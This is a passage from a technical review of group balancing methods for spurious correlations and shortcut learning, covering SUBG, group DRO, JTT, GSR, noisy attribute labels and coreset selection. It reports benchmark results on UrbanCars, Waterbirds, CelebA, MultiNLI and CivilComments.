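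They trained a ResNet-50 and gave SUBG labels for the background, the object or both. The table converts their results into accuracies. The first column of figures weights the groups as in the training set:

| Method | Training proportions | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| SUBG, balanced on background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
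| SUBG, balanced on object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| SUBG, balanced on both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO with both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Balancing on one attribute made the model rely more on the other. After balancing on the background, the background alone predicts the class correctly only 50% of the time, but the object still does so 95% of the time. SUBG also keeps 10% of the images here, so it discards 90% of the counterexamples from which the model could have learned to ignore the object.

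Even when balancing on one shortcut increased reliance on the other, accuracy did not always fall in the hardest case, cars with both an unusual background and an unusual object. Balancing on the background doubled accuracy for these cars. Balancing on the object barely changed it, but accuracy for cars with only an unusual background fell by almost 50 points.

Balancing on both attributes with SUBG removed most of the differences between groups but left only about 1% of the images, and accuracy was poor everywhere. DI, another method that uses the same labels, reached about 89% accuracy both when groups appeared in their training proportions and when both cues were unusual. It is therefore possible to correct two shortcuts at once and keep accuracy high, and SUBG's low scores come from discarding so much data.

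Methods that infer the groups had the same problem, because the network learned the shortcuts at different times. After one epoch, ERM's predictions agreed with the background on 82.6% of validation images and with the object on 60.6%. After two epochs, both were about 71%. JTT's error set therefore depends on when the first model stops training. Stopping after one epoch reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object, and stopping after two did the reverse.

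A developer who knows of only one shortcut may not notice another getting stronger. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual tests confirm only that a model avoids known shortcuts, not that it uses meaningful features. *Peel, Don't Whack* said in November 2026 that a theory of when the Whac-A-Mole effect occurs was still lacking.

Li and colleagues propose training on edited images instead, with a separate last layer for each kind of edit and another classifier that sets each layer's weight. On UrbanCars, the edits swap backgrounds and objects between the classes. The method reached 96.7% accuracy with groups in their training proportions and 90.8% on images where both the background and the object were unusual for the class. It needs no attribute labels, but the developer must know which shortcuts exist and how to edit them.

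### The case against balancing in language tasks

In text, almost any word can act as an attribute. For example, the words "cat" and "sleeping" are correlated with contradictions in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to MultiNLI. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing cannot solve this problem, because too little leaves spurious correlations in the data and too much discards meaningful signal.

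For example, if a developer balances a set of film reviews so that "wonderful" is equally common in positive and negative ones, the word no longer predicts the label by itself, even though it is good evidence of a positive review. A model could still learn from combinations such as "not wonderful". But if the developer also balanced every combination of words, the label would be independent of the text, and the model could not learn to predict it.

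This is a strong argument against balancing every feature that correlates with the label, but a weaker one against balancing a background or gender attribute that there is good reason to consider irrelevant. MultiNLI is an intermediate case, because a negation word is often part of what makes two sentences contradict each other.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also question whether balancing is desirable, and suggest moving from large-scale fine-tuning to zero-shot or few-shot setups, where a pretrained model gets no task examples or only a few. This avoids shortcuts in the task's training set but not those in the pretraining data.

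### Wrong group labels

Group balancing also depends on correct attribute labels. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise via Regularized Annotation*, calculated the effect of random errors. Let the two classes be equally common, let each of the two minority groups have a share π₀ of the data, and let each attribute label be wrong with probability p. The share of examples that carry the label of a given minority group is then

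$$\pi_0^{(p)}=(1-p)\,\pi_0+p\left(\tfrac12-\pi_0\right).$$

The second term consists of majority examples with the wrong label. The majority groups are so large that even a low error rate adds many such examples. If π₀ is 2.5% and 5% of the labels are wrong, only half of the examples labeled as minority belong to the minority.

Subsampling equalizes the labelled groups, not the real ones. The true share of each minority group afterwards is

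$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi_0}{4\,\pi_0^{(p)}}+\frac{p\,\pi_0}{4\left(\tfrac12-\pi_0^{(p)}\right)}.$$

This table gives the shares for π₀ = 2.5%. The last column puts them into the earlier formula for Gaussian groups, again with distances of four standard deviations:

| Wrong attribute labels | Supposed minority examples that are genuine | True share of each minority group after balancing | Worst-group error |
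|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 50% | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 32% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 17% | 4.7% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 19.2% |

When 50% of the attribute labels are wrong, they are random, so balancing has no effect and the error is the same as with ERM. Stromberg and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, wrong labels harm loss weighting exactly as much as they harm subsampling.

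They then tested this by flipping attribute labels at random in half of the validation set and refitting a network's last layer on it. They tuned the penalty strength on the other half, whose labels stayed correct. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | Group subsampling, no wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | Class subsampling | No balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.1 | 83.0 | 78.8 | 74.5 | 44.3 |
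| MultiNLI | 73.2 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 65.5 | 65.4 |
| Waterbirds | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.4 | 91.4 | 87.4 |
| CivilComments | 80.7 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 81.6 | 58.6 |

Only the attribute labels were wrong, so group balancing still balanced the classes. As the errors increase, its accuracy should therefore approach that of class balancing, which is equivalent to ERM in the theory because the classes are already balanced. On CelebA, getting 20% of the labels wrong removed about 60% of group balancing's advantage over class subsampling. On MultiNLI, 10% wrong labels removed nearly all of it. On the other two datasets, class balancing already did about as well as group balancing, so there was little advantage to remove.

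Group-based loss weighting declined similarly. Averaging ten subsampled models raised accuracy on CelebA from 84.1% to 87.3% when all labels were correct, but only from 76.9% to 77.3% when 20% were wrong. Averaging reduces random variation between subsamples, but it doesn't remove the systematic labelling problem they all share.

The experiment assumes that errors are equally likely for every example. In practice, errors probably cluster in ambiguous cases, such as a photograph of a shoreline, and such errors may do more or less harm than random ones.

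### Inferred groups

If the attribute labels are unreliable, a developer can ignore them and guess the groups. Stromberg and colleagues fit a linear classifier with such a strong ℓ1 penalty that it relies mainly on the spurious features. They treat the examples it misclassifies as minority examples and give them more weight when refitting the last layer. Their method scored 83.5% on CelebA regardless of errors in the attribute labels. They claim in their abstract that it outperforms methods based on group labels even when 5% of the labels are wrong, but group subsampling still scored 84.1% on CelebA at that error rate. At 10%, their method scored higher. They also used correct group labels to tune it.

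Kumar used no group labels in an August 2026 report. The method is based on the idea that a fully trained network classifies majority examples by a shared rule but has memorized many minority examples, so its predictions for them are fragile. Kumar blurred each Waterbirds training image and checked whether the predicted class changed. It changed for about 70% of images in both minority groups, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

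Kumar then split each class into images whose prediction changed and images whose prediction did not, and retrained the network with balanced sampling of these four sets. This raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, the result mentioned earlier. The experiment used one dataset and one random seed, and did not compare the method with JTT or other ways of inferring groups.

Of the 462 images whose prediction changed, only 169 belonged to a minority group; the other 293 were false alarms. For group balance, false alarms seem to be more harmful than missed minority examples, although Kumar considers them less harmful. Each of the four sets has a fixed share of the draws, so every false alarm takes draws from genuine minority examples. Based on the published rates, waterbirds on land make up about 26% of the waterbirds drawn, and landbirds on water about 18% of the landbirds. Finding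 every minority image would raise these shares only to about 30% and 21%, while eliminating the false alarms would raise both to about 51%.

### Equal sizes may not be the best proportions

Training on groups of equal size minimizes the average of the groups' losses, but this may not maximize worst-group accuracy, because some groups are harder than others. Suppose a classifier separates two Gaussian groups, one from each class, with a single cut-off. The first group has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. With equal weights, the cut-off with the fewest errors is −0.34, where the error rates are 4.8% and 12.1%. If the second group counts twice as much, the cut-off moves to −0.67 and both error rates are 9.1%.

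Differences in spread between groups may be common. LaBonte and colleagues found that minority groups were usually more spread out than majority groups of the same class.

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, learn the weights from data instead of deriving them from group sizes. Their method, GSR, works as follows:

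1. Hold back part of the training set, such as 10%, and train a network on the rest with ERM.
2. Give all held-back examples equal weight and fit the last layer to them.
3. Measure the loss of each group on a separate target set with group labels.
4. Estimate how a little more weight on each held-back example would change these losses. Raise the weights of examples that would reduce them, with the most emphasis on groups with high losses.
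5. Refit the last layer with the new weights and repeat.

Fitting the last layer again for every example would take too long, so step 4 uses an influence function. For example i and group g, the estimated effect is

$$-\nabla L_g^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i.$$

The gradient ∇ℓᵢ gives the direction in which the example moves the last layer's parameters. The matrix H, the curvature of the weighted training loss, determines how far they move. The gradient ∇L_g converts this movement into a change in the group's loss. A negative result means that giving the example more weight would lower the group's loss. The calculation is practical because it involves only the last layer.

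Qiao and colleagues used half of the validation set as the target set and the other half to choose the final model. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSR | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 82.5 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 81.5 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 70.0 | 82.0 |

GSR averages 1.0 point higher than DFR, mainly because of MultiNLI, where equal group sizes had worked least well. It is no better on Waterbirds and worse on CelebA. The table's 78.4% average for RWG includes a CivilComments score from Idrissi and colleagues, who used the single-attribute version of the dataset. Removing the curvature information in H lowered GSR's average to 79.4%.

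The groups did not have equal total weight in the best GSR models. Minority groups gained weight and majority groups generally lost it, but weights also varied widely within each group. Because of this variation, and because GSR fits its last layer to different data than DFR does, its gain over DFR cannot be attributed to unequal group proportions alone. Hill and colleagues cite the GSR paper when they say that equal balance may not give the highest worst-group accuracy, though it is often close.

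Weighting examples individually also helps when some class labels are wrong. When Qiao and colleagues gave wrong class labels to up to 40% of the held-back data, GSR lost little accuracy because it gave almost no weight to nearly all the mislabelled minority examples. Group balancing would have given them as much weight as the correctly labelled ones. However, GSR still needs correct labels in its target set, and it lowered average accuracy.

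### Which examples should a subset contain?

SUBG chooses at random which examples to keep from the larger groups. Coreset selection methods try to improve on random choice by finding a small subset on which a model learns nearly as well as on all the data. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests how such choices affect rare groups, using ten datasets, five scores for the difficulty of an example and several rules for selecting examples by score, such as taking the hardest or the easiest.

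They measure the spurious correlation in a subset by its bias level,

$$\max_{y,a}\frac{P(a\mid y)}{P(a)}.$$

The bias level is 1 if the attribute is independent of the class. The classes were made as equal in size as possible. On Waterbirds with equal classes, about 95% of waterbirds and 50% of all images have a water background, so the bias level is about 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9.

Three of the scores come from training a model on the full dataset. One of them, EL2N, measures the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct label. In the version of UrbanCars with the object as the attribute, the hardest 10% of images by EL2N had a bias level of 1.54, a random 10% had 1.92, and the easiest 10% had 2.0, the maximum for two equal classes. Selecting easy examples removed almost all the exceptions. The other two scores measure distances between features, and on realistic datasets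 they barely distinguished minority from majority examples.

A lower bias level did not reliably lead to higher worst-group accuracy. These are the results in percent for subsets with 40% of the data, using EL2N:

| Dataset | Random | Hardest | Easiest | Random, groups as equal as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 30.2 | 83.3 |
| CelebA | 58.9 | 38.3 | 79.0 | 71.1 |
| CivilComments | 77.4 | 63.0 | 43.2 | 72.0 |
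| MultiNLI | 60.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 57.6 |

Dharmasiri and colleagues recommend selecting the hardest examples if the groups are unlabelled and the subset is large enough. This beat random selection on six of the ten datasets, tied on one, and lost on CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, so the advice is unreliable for the usual benchmarks. Balancing the groups also did worse than random selection on two of the four datasets in the table, but the groups could be only partly balanced at this subset size. On Waterbirds, exact balance is possible only up to 224 images, or 4.7% of the data.

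They also compared very small subsets of Waterbirds and UrbanCars with equal numbers of examples from each group. Worst-group accuracy was similar or lower when they chose the hardest examples in each group instead of random ones. The hardest examples tend to include mislabelled and highly unusual images, which take up much of a small subset. Leaving out the hardest 3% of examples helped in several of the smallest subsets chosen without group labels. For SUBG, these results favour random selection over choosing the hardest examples.

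### Newer large models

There is little evidence about balancing on newer large models. Most experiments used a ResNet-50 or BERT, and even the larger ConvNeXt-V2 networks that LaBonte and colleagues used are small by 2026 standards. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* listed shortcuts in fine-tuned pretrained models as an open problem in 2024.

Models pretrained on large datasets can still rely on spurious correlations, and balancing a fine-tuning set does not change what they have already learned. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons by 40 points but lowered its overall accuracy by 26.7 points. CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images and not on ImageNet, was less affected,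 but its accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16 points, depending on the version. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in one of the collections used to train CLIP models.

Refitting the last layer may still help. Li and colleagues used their method with edited images on a vision transformer pretrained without labels. The watermark's effect on carton accuracy fell from 24 points to 6, and the model also relied slightly less on backgrounds. They did not test balancing on these models because ImageNet has no labels for the shortcuts.

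*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tests balancing more directly, using text classifiers. It evaluates 19 algorithms, including subsampling, group DRO, JTT and DFR, when the label is correlated with the source of the text. For example, one hospital may supply notes chosen because they mention drug abuse, while another supplies ordinary notes. A classifier can then learn to recognize the hospital, and it will make mistakes when the first hospital starts sending ordinary notes too. The toolkit varies the strength of this correlation in training and testing. Removing the correlation from the training data remained a strong baseline, but this requires knowing the source of every training document.
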